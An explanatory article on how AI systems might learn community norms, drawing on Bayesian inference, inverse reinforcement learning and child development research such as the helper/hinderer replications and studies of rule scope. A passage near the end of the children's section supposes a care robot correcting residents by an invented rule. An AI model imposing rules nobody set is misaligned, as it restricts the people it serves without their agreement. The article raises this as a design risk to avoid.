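# How AI systems can learn moral norms from people, using what is known of human moral learning

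## What it means for a machine to learn norms from people

Researchers in norm learning, a field of artificial intelligence, want machines to work out from what a community does and says how its members expect one another to behave. They draw on moral psychology, the study of how people come to judge right and wrong, and on statistical methods for reaching conclusions from incomplete evidence.

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a new care home employee who has to learn where to walk without disturbing the residents, when it is acceptable to change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these expectations down, so the employee learns them by watching others and noticing corrections and disapproving looks. A care robot would face the same task. Nothing physical stops it from rolling between a resident and the television, so it cannot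 learn what is permitted by testing what is possible. It needs what Li and colleagues call normative competence, the ability to infer from interaction what a community expects and adjust its conduct to match.

### Norms, preferences, habits and laws

A norm is a standard of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and whose breach draws disapproval or punishment. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, set two conditions for an instruction to count as a norm. Enough people in the community must follow it in the relevant context, and enough of them must demand it of each other. This demand distinguishes a norm from a preference, which is what an individual wants whether or not anyone expects it. For example, many people put milk in their coffee without requiring others to do the same, but they do require others to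 queue for coffee.

Habits also lack this demand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example of brushing one's teeth in the morning, which nearly everyone does regardless of whether others do. Laws differ from norms in that an authority writes them down and can amend them, whereas no one can repeal a norm by decision. A rule can be both a law and a norm, such as which side of the road to drive on.

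What people commonly do (a descriptive norm) can differ from what they think ought to be done (a prescriptive norm). *Social Norms* sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a norm when they expect others to conform (an empirical expectation) and believe others think they should conform too (a normative expectation). The anthropologist Colin Turnbull reported that starving hunter-gatherers among the Ik people hunted alone so that no one could oblige them to share the catch. An observer who counted acts of sharing would have found few and might have concluded that the Ik had no norm of sharing, even though they hunted alone because of that norm. People also misjudge each other. In one set of interviews, every landlord was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they thought only half of other landlords would be.

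Researchers disagree about whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions. Malle and colleagues argue that a norm is still a norm even if nobody has ever needed to enforce it. That is plausible, but it creates a problem for a learner, because when everyone follows a rule, there are no violations for people to object to. Researchers also disagree about which norms count as moral. The psychologist Elliot Turiel tied morality to harm, injustice and the violation of rights, so on his view wearing pyjamas to school breaks only a convention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* recounts, Richard Shweder and Jonathan Haidt replied that people outside the West treat a much wider range of acts as moral matters.

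### Why not write the norms in?

A designer who tried to list the home's rules and program them would first face the problem of how many there are. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reading the Room* that a community classifies almost every behaviour as acceptable or not, and that many of its rules are arbitrary, so they can't be derived from a general principle. The list grows further because rules differ between contexts. When Malle and colleagues asked people which prescriptions applied in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the norms people named were specific to one scene.

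Groups also differ in their norms, sometimes in fine detail. In *Moral Learning*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nichols (2026) compares rules on marrying a first cousin. Parts of Korea forbid it absolutely, Saudi Arabia permits it, and in parts of south India it is wrong to marry the child of one's mother's sister but not the child of one's mother's brother. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. Societies differed in how permissive they were overall and in how they treated particular behaviours in particular situations. Compared with data from twenty years earlier, norms had loosened in general but tightened for the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A list of norms that was accurate when a robot was built would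 therefore gradually become outdated.

Norms also have exceptions. Staff knock before they enter a resident's room, unless they have just heard someone fall. People can usually recognise an exception when it arises, though few could list them all beforehand.

None of this makes learning safe by itself. A machine that learns prohibitions by breaking them exposes other people to harm, and some of its teachers may try to corrupt it. Malle and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid, in which designers supply a starting set of legal, moral and social norms that the machine then revises and extends. This is a sensible compromise for a care home, where a robot should know from the start not to block a fire exit.

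### Evidence, and three things to be unsure of

The robot's most plentiful evidence is how people behave. Behavior shows how common a practice is, but it shows little about prohibitions, because someone who obeys a prohibition usually does nothing an observer could see. Behavior reflects desires as well as norms. Malle and colleagues give the example of a hot day at the beach, when many people eat ice cream and many queue for it, but only the queueing follows a norm. Two clues help distinguish norms from desires. People queue in much the same way but eat in many different ways. They also queue even though everyone would rather be served at once, so something other than desire must keep them in line.

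Sanctions, the responses people use to mark conduct as a breach, are more informative. A scolding shows the offender and any bystander which conduct broke a rule, and its intensity suggests how seriously people take that rule. Praise is less useful because people rarely praise mere compliance. But many sanctions are hard to interpret. Wynn and colleagues note that people often punish with silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which shows which rule was broken.

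Researchers can also ask for judgements, as Eriksson and colleagues did. An earlier American experiment, which *Appropriateness ratings of everyday behaviors in the United States* revisits, had college students rate 15 behaviours in each of 15 situations. Most of the variation in their ratings came from differences between behaviours and between situations, and less came from differences between students, as one would expect if the students were reporting a shared standard rather than their own tastes. The last kind of evidence is testimony, in which the learner is told the rule. It is the most direct kind and, according to Malle and colleagues, among the rarest. But a robot told to keep quiet when residents are resting must still recognise when they are resting.

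Even with all this evidence, the robot could be unsure what the norm is. Staff may be keeping out of the space in front of the television, or they may be avoiding one irritable resident who sits there. The robot could also be unsure of the norm's scope, meaning whom and what it covers. A rule against entering the kitchen may bind residents and visitors but not the cook, and Nichols mentions that the Mbuti think it wrong to steal from each other but acceptable to take from outsiders.

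The remaining uncertainty is whether the norm deserves to be followed. Suppose the staff of one care home talk over residents with dementia as if they were absent, and frown on a colleague who stops to ask such a resident's opinion. The robot could become almost certain that this norm exists, but more observation of this kind wouldn't help it decide whether to comply. Real communities have long upheld norms that discriminate against women and minorities. Even young children can judge an act apart from the rules around them. Dahl and Srinivasan (2026), in *Moral Development*, report that three- and four-year-olds typically call hitting wrong even where no rule forbids it and adults have allowed it. A machine modeled on human moral learning would therefore need some ability to criticize the norms it is taught.

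### Bayes' rule

The first two uncertainties suit a standard piece of probability theory. Bayesian inference means revising the probability of each hypothesis in proportion to how well it predicted the evidence. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis H before seeing the evidence E. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of H after seeing E. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing E if H is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of seeing E.

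In an invented example, a robot in a care home starts with a 20% probability that the home has a norm of asking residents before changing the channel. If the norm exists, carers ask 90% of the time. If it doesn't, half of them ask anyway because they like to chat. The robot then sees one carer ask. The probability that the norm exists and the carer asks is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability that it doesn't exist and the carer asks is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The posterior probability of the norm is therefore 0.18 / 0.58, or 31%. The increase is modest because carers might ask even without a norm.

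Next a visitor, who knows the home's customs no better than the robot does, changes the channel without asking, and a resident scolds the visitor. Suppose such an act draws a scolding 60% of the time if there is a norm and 5% of the time if there is none. The scolding then multiplies the odds of a norm by twelve, raising its probability from 31% to 84%. If everyone had stayed silent, the probability would have fallen to 16%. Silence is much weaker evidence because people often let a breach pass. The result also depends on the prior. If it had been 1% instead of 20%, asking and scolding together would have raised the probability to only 18%. Much of the disagreement about how people learn norms is, in effect, disagreement about the priors and hypotheses they start with.

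### Inverse planning and inverse reinforcement learning

To use conduct as evidence, a learner needs likelihoods for it: how probable is this action, if the person has that goal? Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, get them from an assumption of rough rationality. People tend to choose actions that serve their goals efficiently in their circumstances. A planner works forwards from a goal to actions, and an observer can run the same reasoning backwards with Bayes' rule:

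P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The model assumes only that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals. It makes the probability of each action proportional to e^(β × value), where value is how well the action serves the person's goal. A high β describes someone who nearly always takes the best option, and a low β describes someone who chooses erratically.

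Baker and colleagues tested the idea on 16 people, who watched a dot move through simple mazes towards one of three marked goals and rated, at pauses, where it was heading. In one comparison, the dot went around a wall. When the wall was solid, the detour gave little evidence about which of two goals the dot was heading for. When the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to one of them, participants rated that goal less likely early on, because a dot heading there would have gone through the gap. The model predicted these judgements closely, and the version that fitted best allowed the dot's goal to change along the way. The participants knew all the possible goals in advance, which observers of real people seldom do.

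The maze experiments concern inferring goals, and norms complicate that inference. If a carer takes the long way around the common room, an observer who considers only goals will guess that the carer has an errand by the window. An observer who also considers norms might instead guess that the carer is following a rule against walking in front of the television. The detour is evidence for both explanations, but a learner can consider the second only if its hypotheses include norms.

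Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the engineering counterpart of inverse planning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers supply a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or outcome, and an agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total reward. IRL instead infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). IRL is useful because people can demonstrate many things, such as scrambling an egg, for which they could not write a reward function. The main difficulty, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, is that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because all behaviour would earn the same total.

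Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can learn preferences at scale. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Malle and colleagues argue that IRL needs additions to learn norms, because by itself it cannot distinguish actions that benefit the individual from those that benefit the community, or rules for some people from rules for all. For example, a machine that learned the rules of a classroom from how pupils behave would classify the teacher's behaviour as rule-breaking.

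### Where moral knowledge comes from

A new care worker gets by after a few shifts, and the contrast with 110 million trips is one reason to take people as a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020), newcomers to a community have to work out its rules, to whom and when they apply, and what happens when someone breaks them, and children learn much of this without deliberate teaching. Researchers disagree about how children do this, and Nichols reviews the main positions.

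On associative accounts, people come to feel bad about an act after experiencing it together with something unpleasant, such as punishment or another's distress. Other animals also learn this way. In a 1964 experiment, monkeys learned to pull a chain for food, and then the chain began to give another monkey an electric shock as well. Several stopped pulling and went without the food, presumably because they had linked the chain to the other monkey's shrieks. Association is a powerful and simple mechanism. It is less clear how it could produce some of the distinctions people draw, such as the one Nichols describes between "people shouldn't do this" and "I am required to stop people from doing this", since an unpleasant feeling about the act is compatible with both.

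Nativists argue that crucial parts of moral thought depend on an innate faculty dedicated to acquiring morality. They reason by analogy with language, where children master subtle grammatical rules that no one has explained to them. On their view, local custom fills in the details. Dahl and Srinivasan note that present-day nativists leave room for cultural learning.

Defenders of statistical learning think people can learn moral rules through general-purpose inference. A rule may apply to everyone or only to some people, and it may cover only what a person intends or also what the person merely foresees. According to May's (2023) *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, the guiding questions of Nichols's 2021 book are how people learn such distinctions and whether the process is rational. One proposed mechanism is the size principle, under which each example that fits both a narrow and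 a broad rule favors the narrow one. Nativists and defenders of statistical learning disagree mainly about whether the evidence children receive is rich enough to single out the rules they end up with.

Testimony can teach children norms that they could not learn from observation alone. A child who has never seen anyone eat pork cannot tell from conduct whether it is forbidden or just unavailable, but a parent can settle the question in one sentence. The child must still judge whom to believe. These accounts can be combined, and probably have to be, because *Moral learning* (2018), a chapter in *The Routledge Handbook of Moral Epistemology*, found significant limits in habit learning, emotional attunement and statistical learning. Dahl and Srinivasan describe the constructivist view that children also actively make sense of their dealings with others, which would help explain why new generations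 sometimes reject the morality of their elders.

Machines that learn from people combine these ideas in different ways, and they can be compared by asking the same few questions. What does the system learn: a preference, a norm, or only a way of behaving that happens to comply with one? Does its evidence come from conduct, sanctions, judgements or testimony, and how much does it need? Does it produce a single best guess, spread probability over several rules, or use a belief function, which can leave some weight uncommitted? Did its designers test it on people or on simulated communities, and in situations it had already encountered or in new ones? Did they test it against rules that it could not have had information about beforehand?

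## What young children learn about norms by watching others

Babies cannot say what they think is right, so psychologists infer it from what babies reach for and how long they look. From the age of two or three, children object aloud when someone does something the wrong way, which is much better evidence that they regard a rule as binding.

### Helpers and hinderers

*The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) describes the best-known experiment with babies, in which Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom showed infants a climber puppet that tried and failed to get up a steep hill. Sometimes a helper bumped it up from below, and sometimes a hinderer bumped it back down. After the infants had watched this repeatedly, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer to reach for. In the results published in 2007, 14 of 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the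 helper. The researchers concluded that infants evaluate others by how they treat third parties, long before anyone could have explained why helping is good.

Other psychologists soon offered a simpler explanation. The climber bounced when it reached the top, so infants might have liked whichever puppet they associated with bouncing. Hamlin then ran experiments to separate the effect of the bouncing from the effect of signs of what the climber wanted, and found that infants' preference for the helper depended on the climber looking towards its goal. This favoured the social explanation, but also meant that a small change to the climber's eyes could make the effect disappear.

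Most attempts to repeat the finding have failed. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, showed animated videos to 32 infants aged 14 to 16 months, after taking detailed advice from Hamlin. Half of the infants reached for the helper. Lucca and colleagues reported the largest attempt, by the ManyBabies consortium of infant laboratories, in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Thirty-seven laboratories on five continents tested 1,018 infants, and the analysis included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Of those who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper. In a comparison condition, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and 56% of infants chose the one that had pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. A study of this size would easily have detected a preference close to the original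 experiment's 26 out of 28.

Some evidence still supports the broader claim. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports that infants looked more at a helper than at a hinderer in a scene involving a ball. The paper suggests that this scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene, and that looking may be a more sensitive measure than a single reach. But looking at someone is weak evidence of approving of them, and the same infants had trouble with characters who helped on one occasion and hindered on another.

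Researchers can no longer be confident that babies under one prefer those who help others, but separate experiments show that infants respond to others' distress. Nichols describes a 1971 study in which newborns cried more at a recording of another newborn's crying than at an older baby's crying, a synthetic cry or white noise, and independent groups have repeated the result. By six months, babies near a crying peer often lean towards the other child or touch them. A learner who already dislikes others' distress can more easily learn norms against causing it.

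### What infants expect of a fair character

Researchers study infants' expectations about fairness mainly by measuring surprise. Infants tend to look longer at events they did not expect, so researchers show them an equal and an unequal division of goods and time how long they watch each. *Social Influences on Early Fairness Expectations in Toddlers* (2025) lists studies that found sensitivity to unequal shares at ages ranging from four to 21 months. Infants' expectations also depend on the circumstances. Nineteen-month-olds found an equal division surprising when one recipient had done more of the work, and 17-month-olds expected people to favour their own group when there was not enough for everyone.

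Zeng, Gill and Sommerville (2026), in *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions*, asked whether infants' expectation depends on who is sharing. They tested 160 infants aged 12 to 24 months over video calls. Most of the infants watched an animation four times in which a yellow circle chased and hit a blue circle, until a red square moved between them and shielded the victim. In a bystander version, the third character kept away and left. In a control version, the shapes moved at random without touching. Each infant then saw one of the characters share four strawberries between two newcomers, once equally and once three to one.

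The table shows how many seconds, on average, infants watched each division. It includes results from a second experiment, in which the researchers repeated two of the conditions with 96 new infants.

| Role of the character who shared | Infants | Equal shares | Unequal shares | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protector | 32 | 10.7 | 16.2 | Yes |
| Victim | 32 | 9.5 | 13.5 | Yes |
| Random mover | 32 | 10.6 | 14.0 | No |
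| Bystander | 32 | 9.9 | 8.6 | No |
| Aggressor | 32 | 13.4 | 9.3 | Yes |
| Protector, second experiment | 48 | 9.1 | 11.8 | Yes |
| Aggressor, second experiment | 48 | 13.1 | 12.0 | No |

The most secure result, found in both experiments, is that infants expected different things of protectors and aggressors. Only the first experiment found that infants actively expect an aggressor to be unfair. Infants reacted to unequal sharing by the random movers nearly as strongly as to unequal sharing by a protector, and a direct comparison found no reliable difference between the two. One explanation is that infants expect fairness by default and stop expecting it of someone they have seen attack another.

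Experience with other children may matter too. In the second experiment, infants who had siblings and went to daycare distinguished the protector from the aggressor more sharply than infants who had neither, while age by itself made no measurable difference. This result is consistent with infants learning about character from the people around them, but Zeng and colleagues present the analysis as exploratory, and it depends on small groups.

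Infants' surprise shows what they expect someone to do, which is closer to a descriptive norm than to a prescriptive one. It doesn't show that they think anyone ought to share equally. Earlier studies that Zeng and colleagues cite come somewhat closer to showing a prescriptive norm, since they found that infants in their second year associate fair characters with praise and unfair ones with admonishment.

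### Protest at a broken rule

Once children can talk, researchers can test whether they treat a norm as prescriptive by having someone break it. In *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008), an experimenter taught two- and three-year-olds a simple game. After they had played for a while, a puppet asked to join in and then made a mistake. In the control conditions, the puppet performed the same action in a context where it broke no rule. Children of both ages objected to the mistake, and three-year-olds often did so in the language of rules, with remarks such as "No! It does not go like this!"

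The control rules out the possibility that children simply disliked the action. They objected to it as a move in that game. The puppet's mistake also did the child no harm, so the protest looks like enforcement of a shared standard. In a review of such experiments, Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call this understanding agent-neutral, meaning that the child applies the rule to whoever is playing. They report the same pattern in games of pretence, where the rules are implicit.

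Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, question how much the method can show. A child might protest because the puppet did something unexpected, or because the child wanted the game to continue as before. The control does not fully exclude these explanations, since changing the context also changes what the child expects to happen. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* (2026) reviews earlier work showing that five-year-olds protest at violations in a competitive game even when the violation would benefit them. A child who only wanted to get their own way would have kept quiet, but the simpler explanations remain possible for two-year-olds.

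In the 2008 experiment, an adult taught the children the game, but later studies left out the teaching. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language*, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2011) showed children new actions without using phrases like "this is the way it goes" or the manner adults adopt when teaching. The children still treated the actions as having a right and a wrong way to do them.

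*Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that three-year-olds inferred a norm after seeing an adult do something confidently with an object just once, even though nothing in the adult's words or manner suggested that there was a proper way to do it. When someone else used the object differently, some of the children objected. The researchers call children of this age promiscuous normativists. According to the 2026 review, by age five children also make up their own norms when they play an unfamiliar game together.

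A single action is very little evidence, so children must be relying mostly on what they already assume. In Bayesian terms, they seem to start with a high prior that what an adult deliberately does with an object is the right way to use it. That is a good guess for much of what adults do with cups, shoes and toothbrushes. The experiments do not show how confident each child was, because a child who is certain of a rule may protest in the same words as one who thinks it only slightly more likely than not.

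### Moral rules and conventions

Children do not treat all rules alike. Elliot Turiel and Judith Smetana developed questions to find out which rules children see as moral and which they see as conventions. Researchers ask whether it would be all right to hit another child if the teacher allowed it, or if there were no rule against it. They also ask whether it would be all right at a different school or in another country. A rule counts as moral if the child says the act would still be wrong in all these cases, and as a convention if permission or a change of place would make the act acceptable. Researchers also ask how serious the offence is and how much punishment it deserves.

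In *Preschool Children's Conceptions of Moral and Social Rules* (1981), Smetana showed 44 children aged between two and a half and nearly five pictures of ten misdeeds familiar from nursery school. Hitting another child or taking their apple is a typical moral offence, while sitting in the wrong place at story time is a typical conventional one. The children judged moral offences more serious and more deserving of punishment than conventional ones, and were more likely to say that moral offences would be wrong without a rule and in other places.

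The distinction also affects whom children hold to a rule. In *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (2012), Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello had puppets from the child's own group and from another group break rules. Three-year-olds protested equally against both groups when the act harmed someone. When a puppet broke the rules of a game, they protested only if it belonged to their own group. The result fits the idea that children think conventions apply only to members of a group, while harm is wrong for everyone.

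Critics doubt that the questions pick out two distinct kinds of rule. In *Norms with Feeling* (2002), Nichols found that people judged disgusting behaviour at the dinner table, such as spitting in a glass before drinking from it, to be wrong even if the host permitted it. The act harms nobody, but the rule against it passes a test meant for moral rules. Kelly, Stich and colleagues found the reverse in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). Many of the adults they asked thought it was acceptable for an officer to whip a drunken sailor three hundred years ago, when whipping was a lawful punishment, but not today. These judgments of a serious harm seem to depend on time and authority, as judgments about conventions do. Defenders of the distinction can answer that participants may have excused the officer for not knowing better, or may have thought the sailor deserved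 the whipping. These replies explain some of the answers, but they also imply that a yes or no to one question cannot settle what kind of rule someone has in mind.

*No Fair!* (2026), a study of children's views on rewards for merit, starts from the fact that researchers still do not know whether children regard even an unfair division as a moral offence or a breach of convention. For a machine, learning where each rule applies and who can change it may be more useful than labelling the rule moral or conventional. A care robot that moves to another home has to determine which rules still apply there, and one that receives an instruction from the manager has to determine which rules the manager can waive. It could learn the two things separately for each rule, without assuming that no authority can change a rule that applies everywhere.

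### Giving in different cultures

If local norms shape children, their generosity should differ from place to place. The earliest hint of this comes from *Altruistic food sharing behavior by human infants after a hunger manipulation* (2020), in which Barragan, Brooks and Meltzoff tested 96 children aged 19 months. An adult stranger dropped a piece of fruit within the child's reach, then tried and failed to reach it. In the first experiment, 58% of children picked up the fruit and gave it back, compared with 4% when the adult didn't seem to want it. In a second experiment, with children who were due a meal and presumably hungry, the figures were 37% and 0%.

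Toddlers with siblings and those from Latino and Asian households gave food to a stranger more often, a difference that later inspired an AI experiment on learning to share. The difference is suggestive, but it comes from comparing subgroups within a fairly small American sample. It also does not show that the children had learned a norm, since a toddler used to handing food to a brother or sister might hand it to a stranger out of habit.

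Evidence from older children is stronger. Dorsa Amir, Katherine McAuliffe and colleagues studied 413 children aged 5 to 13 in the urban United States, Canada, Peru, rural Uganda and the Shuar communities of Amazonian Ecuador, who live by hunting and small-scale farming. Duke University's *How Cultural Norms Shape Childhood Development* (2026) describes four games that measured fairness, trust, forgiveness and honesty, often by testing whether children would give something up to act on them. Boston College's *The emergence of cooperation* (2026) describes the fairness game, in which children used a wooden apparatus to accept or reject uneven divisions of sweets between themselves and another child. The researchers also asked 163 other children and 86 adults what the right thing to do was, so they could compare children's behaviour with their community's own standard. Many earlier studies measured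 behaviour and guessed at the norm.

The youngest children in all five societies mostly chose whatever got them the most. Between about eight and thirteen, their behaviour moved towards what adults in their own community considered right, especially in fairness and trust. In some societies, children increasingly turned down unfair advantages or shared with anonymous others. Shuar children focused on avoiding waste, which Shuar adults also endorsed. A researcher who took the American pattern as the standard would have recorded the Shuar children as failing to learn fairness, when they were learning a different norm. Honesty developed differently, in that children often knew they should tell the truth before they consistently did so. Children and adults in all five societies agreed on forgiving accidental mistakes.

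The convergence could have causes other than norm learning. Where food is sometimes scarce, children may avoid waste because they have experienced shortages, whether or not anyone expects it of them. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports an experiment that helps to separate norms from wishes. German children aged six to nine were more likely to share with another child when told they could share as they thought they ought to than when told they could share as they wished. The children evidently knew a norm that differed from their own preference.

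Children may also learn similar norms in different ways. The same 2026 paper reports a study of sharing among two neighbouring peoples of the Congo Basin, the BaYaka and the Bandongo, with participants from age five to adulthood. Norms for sharing within the group and with the other group both emerged in middle childhood, although the researchers had expected children to learn the within-group norms first. Bandongo adults said they had learned both mainly through instruction, while BaYaka adults mentioned observation more. Adults' recollections of childhood are weak evidence of how they learned. Still, a machine that could learn only from explicit correction would probably miss much of what a BaYaka child learns. McAuliffe's team is now comparing how adult and child models influence children's fairness and trustworthiness, which should be a more direct test of how children learn norms.

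Cultures can also share a norm but carry it out differently. *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* (2026) covers four- to nine-year-olds in Germany, Argentina, Namibia, Bolivia and two communities in Kenya. In the farming and herding communities, children do a large share of the household work, while German children have few such duties and are rarely out of an adult's sight. Children in all six groups reliably helped one another, though in different ways. Children can also adjust quickly to a new group. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* (2025) found that after brief exposure to a new setting, children inferred its norms of generosity and changed their behaviour to match.

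### What a designer can take from children

The preschool experiments suggest that people need so little evidence partly because they expect conduct to follow rules. A designer could give a machine the same expectation by raising its prior probability that a norm exists. In the earlier example of the television channel, seeing one carer ask raised the robot's probability of a norm from 20% to 31%. Had the robot started at 60%, the same observation would have raised it to 73%. The robot would then act correctly much sooner in a home that does have the norm.

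In a home without the norm, the robot would reach the wrong conclusion just as quickly. If scoldings were as likely as in the earlier example, it would need to see three breaches go unscolded before its confidence in the norm fell from 73% to 17%. It may never see them. If the carers all happen to ask because they like to chat, nobody breaks the supposed norm, and the robot can't test it by obeying it.

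A robot that learns norms by watching people may mistake a habit for a rule, and how much this matters depends on what the robot then does. Following a norm that does not exist usually does little harm, perhaps leading to a needless question to a resident. But three-year-olds also correct other people, and a robot that did the same would impose an invented rule on residents who never agreed to it. A designer might therefore let the robot comply on slight evidence, require much more before it objects to anyone else's conduct, and have it ask someone when it cannot tell a rule from a habit. The robot would also have to work out how far each rule extends. People do this from a few examples, and researchers have modelled how they do it in some detail.

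## How people infer a rule's scope from a few examples

A carer props open a fire door with a chair, and the manager says this is against the rules. A new employee who overhears could understand the rule in two ways. It might forbid staff from propping fire doors open, or it might require them to make sure no fire door stands open. Someone who walks past a door that a colleague has propped open would break only the second version of the rule. Psychologists call a rule act-based if it forbids only producing an outcome, and consequence-based if it also forbids allowing the outcome.

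Many moral rules are act-based. May points out that the rules against stealing and breaking promises forbid people to do these things but don't require them to stop others from doing them. Some rules also treat intended harm differently from harm that a person merely foresees. May contrasts making a classmate cry to create a diversion with setting off a fire alarm that makes the classmate cry as a side effect.

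Adults rarely explain these distinctions. In *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir cite an analysis of parents' conversations with young children that found explicit moral instruction was rare and mostly took the form of "no!" or "don't!". A child who hears only this learns that certain acts are wrong, but not how far the rule extends. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Nichols, Kumar and colleagues argue that children could infer these distinctions from very little evidence through sound statistical reasoning.

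### The size principle

*When in Rome, do as Bayesians do* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2020) illustrates the reasoning with dice. Someone rolls a die that has either four sides or ten, and the first eight rolls are 1, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 4 and 1. Either die could produce these numbers, but a ten-sided die would almost certainly have rolled something above four. The probability of this exact sequence is (1/4)^8 with four sides and (1/10)^8 with ten, so the sequence is about 1,500 times as probable with the four-sided die.

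The same reasoning applies to rules if people draw their examples of violations at random, and independently, from everything the rule forbids. When a rule forbids a certain number of equally likely kinds of conduct (its size), each kind has a probability of 1/size of being the example. For n examples, the probabilities multiply:

P(examples | rule) = (1/size)^n

This holds as long as the rule covers every example. If even one falls outside the rule, the probability is zero.

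Suppose the narrow, act-based rule about fire doors covers four ways of propping a door open, and the wide, consequence-based rule covers those four plus eight ways of leaving a door open, making 12. The employee then hears of three violations, all of them cases of propping. Their probability is (1/4)^3, or 1/64, under the narrow rule and (1/12)^3, or 1/1,728, under the wide one. These examples favour the narrow rule by 27 to 1, so if the two rules started out equally likely, the narrow one now has a probability of 96%. An employee who had thought the wide rule nine times as likely would still favour the narrow one by 3 to 1. But a single reprimand for walking past an open door would eliminate the narrow rule, which covers only propping.

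If the rule also covered walking past, it would be a suspicious coincidence that every example involved propping. This reasoning is an instance of the size principle, which explains how a learner can find a rule's limits when nobody mentions them.

### Teaching people invented rules

*Rational Learners and Moral Rules* reports experiments in which people learned new rules from sample violations and then judged further cases. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the paper, participants who saw examples of someone causing an outcome applied the rule to other people who caused other outcomes. Participants counted failing to prevent an outcome as a violation only when the examples had included such failures.

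In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, Ayars and Nichols (2017) report that participants inferred an act-based rule from a single example of someone intentionally causing an outcome. The size principle alone does not easily explain this, because one example in the fire-door case gives odds of only 3 to 1. The participants probably expected rules to be act-based before they saw any evidence.

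Ayars and Nichols propose that people learn that expectation, though it could be innate. On their account, people form what the philosopher Nelson Goodman called an overhypothesis, a general belief about what things of some kind are like. Someone who has opened several bags of marbles and found that each held only one colour will guess the colour of the next bag from one marble. Similarly, someone who has learned many act-based rules will expect the next rule to be act-based.

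Researchers tested how people infer a rule's scope from examples in three studies. In one, participants learned three act-based rules or three consequence-based rules before seeing a new rule. Those who had learned consequence-based rules were more likely to think that the new rule also prohibited allowing the outcome. Another study found that three consequence-based rules shifted expectations more than a single one did. In the third, participants saw laws that punish only deliberate acts or laws that also punish accidents. Those who saw laws that also punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule did too.

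These results show that experience can change the expectation, even within one session. The expectation could still be innate, because people may be able to revise innate expectations. The proposal also raises the question of why most rules are act-based. In *Rational Rules* (2021), Nichols answers that such rules help people reach common goals effectively, partly because they are easy to follow and enforce.

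May cautions that wide rules are common too. People wrong each other by failing to pay debts, answer emails, wash dishes or remember birthdays, none of which requires a deliberate act. The size principle can accommodate these rules, since people do get blamed for such omissions. But a complete account has to explain how children learn both wide and narrow rules, and the experiments concentrate on why people favour narrow ones.

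### Whom a rule covers

A rule's scope also includes who has to follow it. Partington and colleagues point out that most rules apply only to some people. For example, only cashiers may take money from the till. They call a rule parochial if it covers one group and inclusive if it covers everyone.

The researchers tested 480 adults with an imaginary island of about 100 creatures, some called Hibbles and others Glerks. About 35% of each group wore a ribbon. A video showed four ribbon-wearers, all from the same group, and labelled each as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The researchers varied the size of the violators' group. They later gave the task to 120 children aged five to eight over video calls.

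If the violators' group makes up 20% of the island, the size principle favours a parochial rule by (1/0.2)^4, or 625 to 1. If it makes up 80%, the odds are only 2.4 to 1. The table shows the probability of an inclusive rule under a model that starts with even priors, alongside how often participants applied the rule to the other group.

| Violators' group as a share of the island | Model | Adults | Children aged 5–8 |
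|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 55% |

Adults' and older children's answers shifted in the predicted direction. Among seven- and eight-year-olds, the share of usable answers that applied the rule to everyone, including a visitor to the island, rose from 24% when the violators came from the minority to 55% when they came from the majority. Among five- and six-year-olds, the share was about 60% in both cases, although those who could put the rule into words showed some sensitivity to group size. Three- and four-year-olds already use proportions to work out what someone likes, for instance when a person picks blue flowers from a box of mostly red circles. Learning whom a norm covers may therefore work differently from learning what someone likes.

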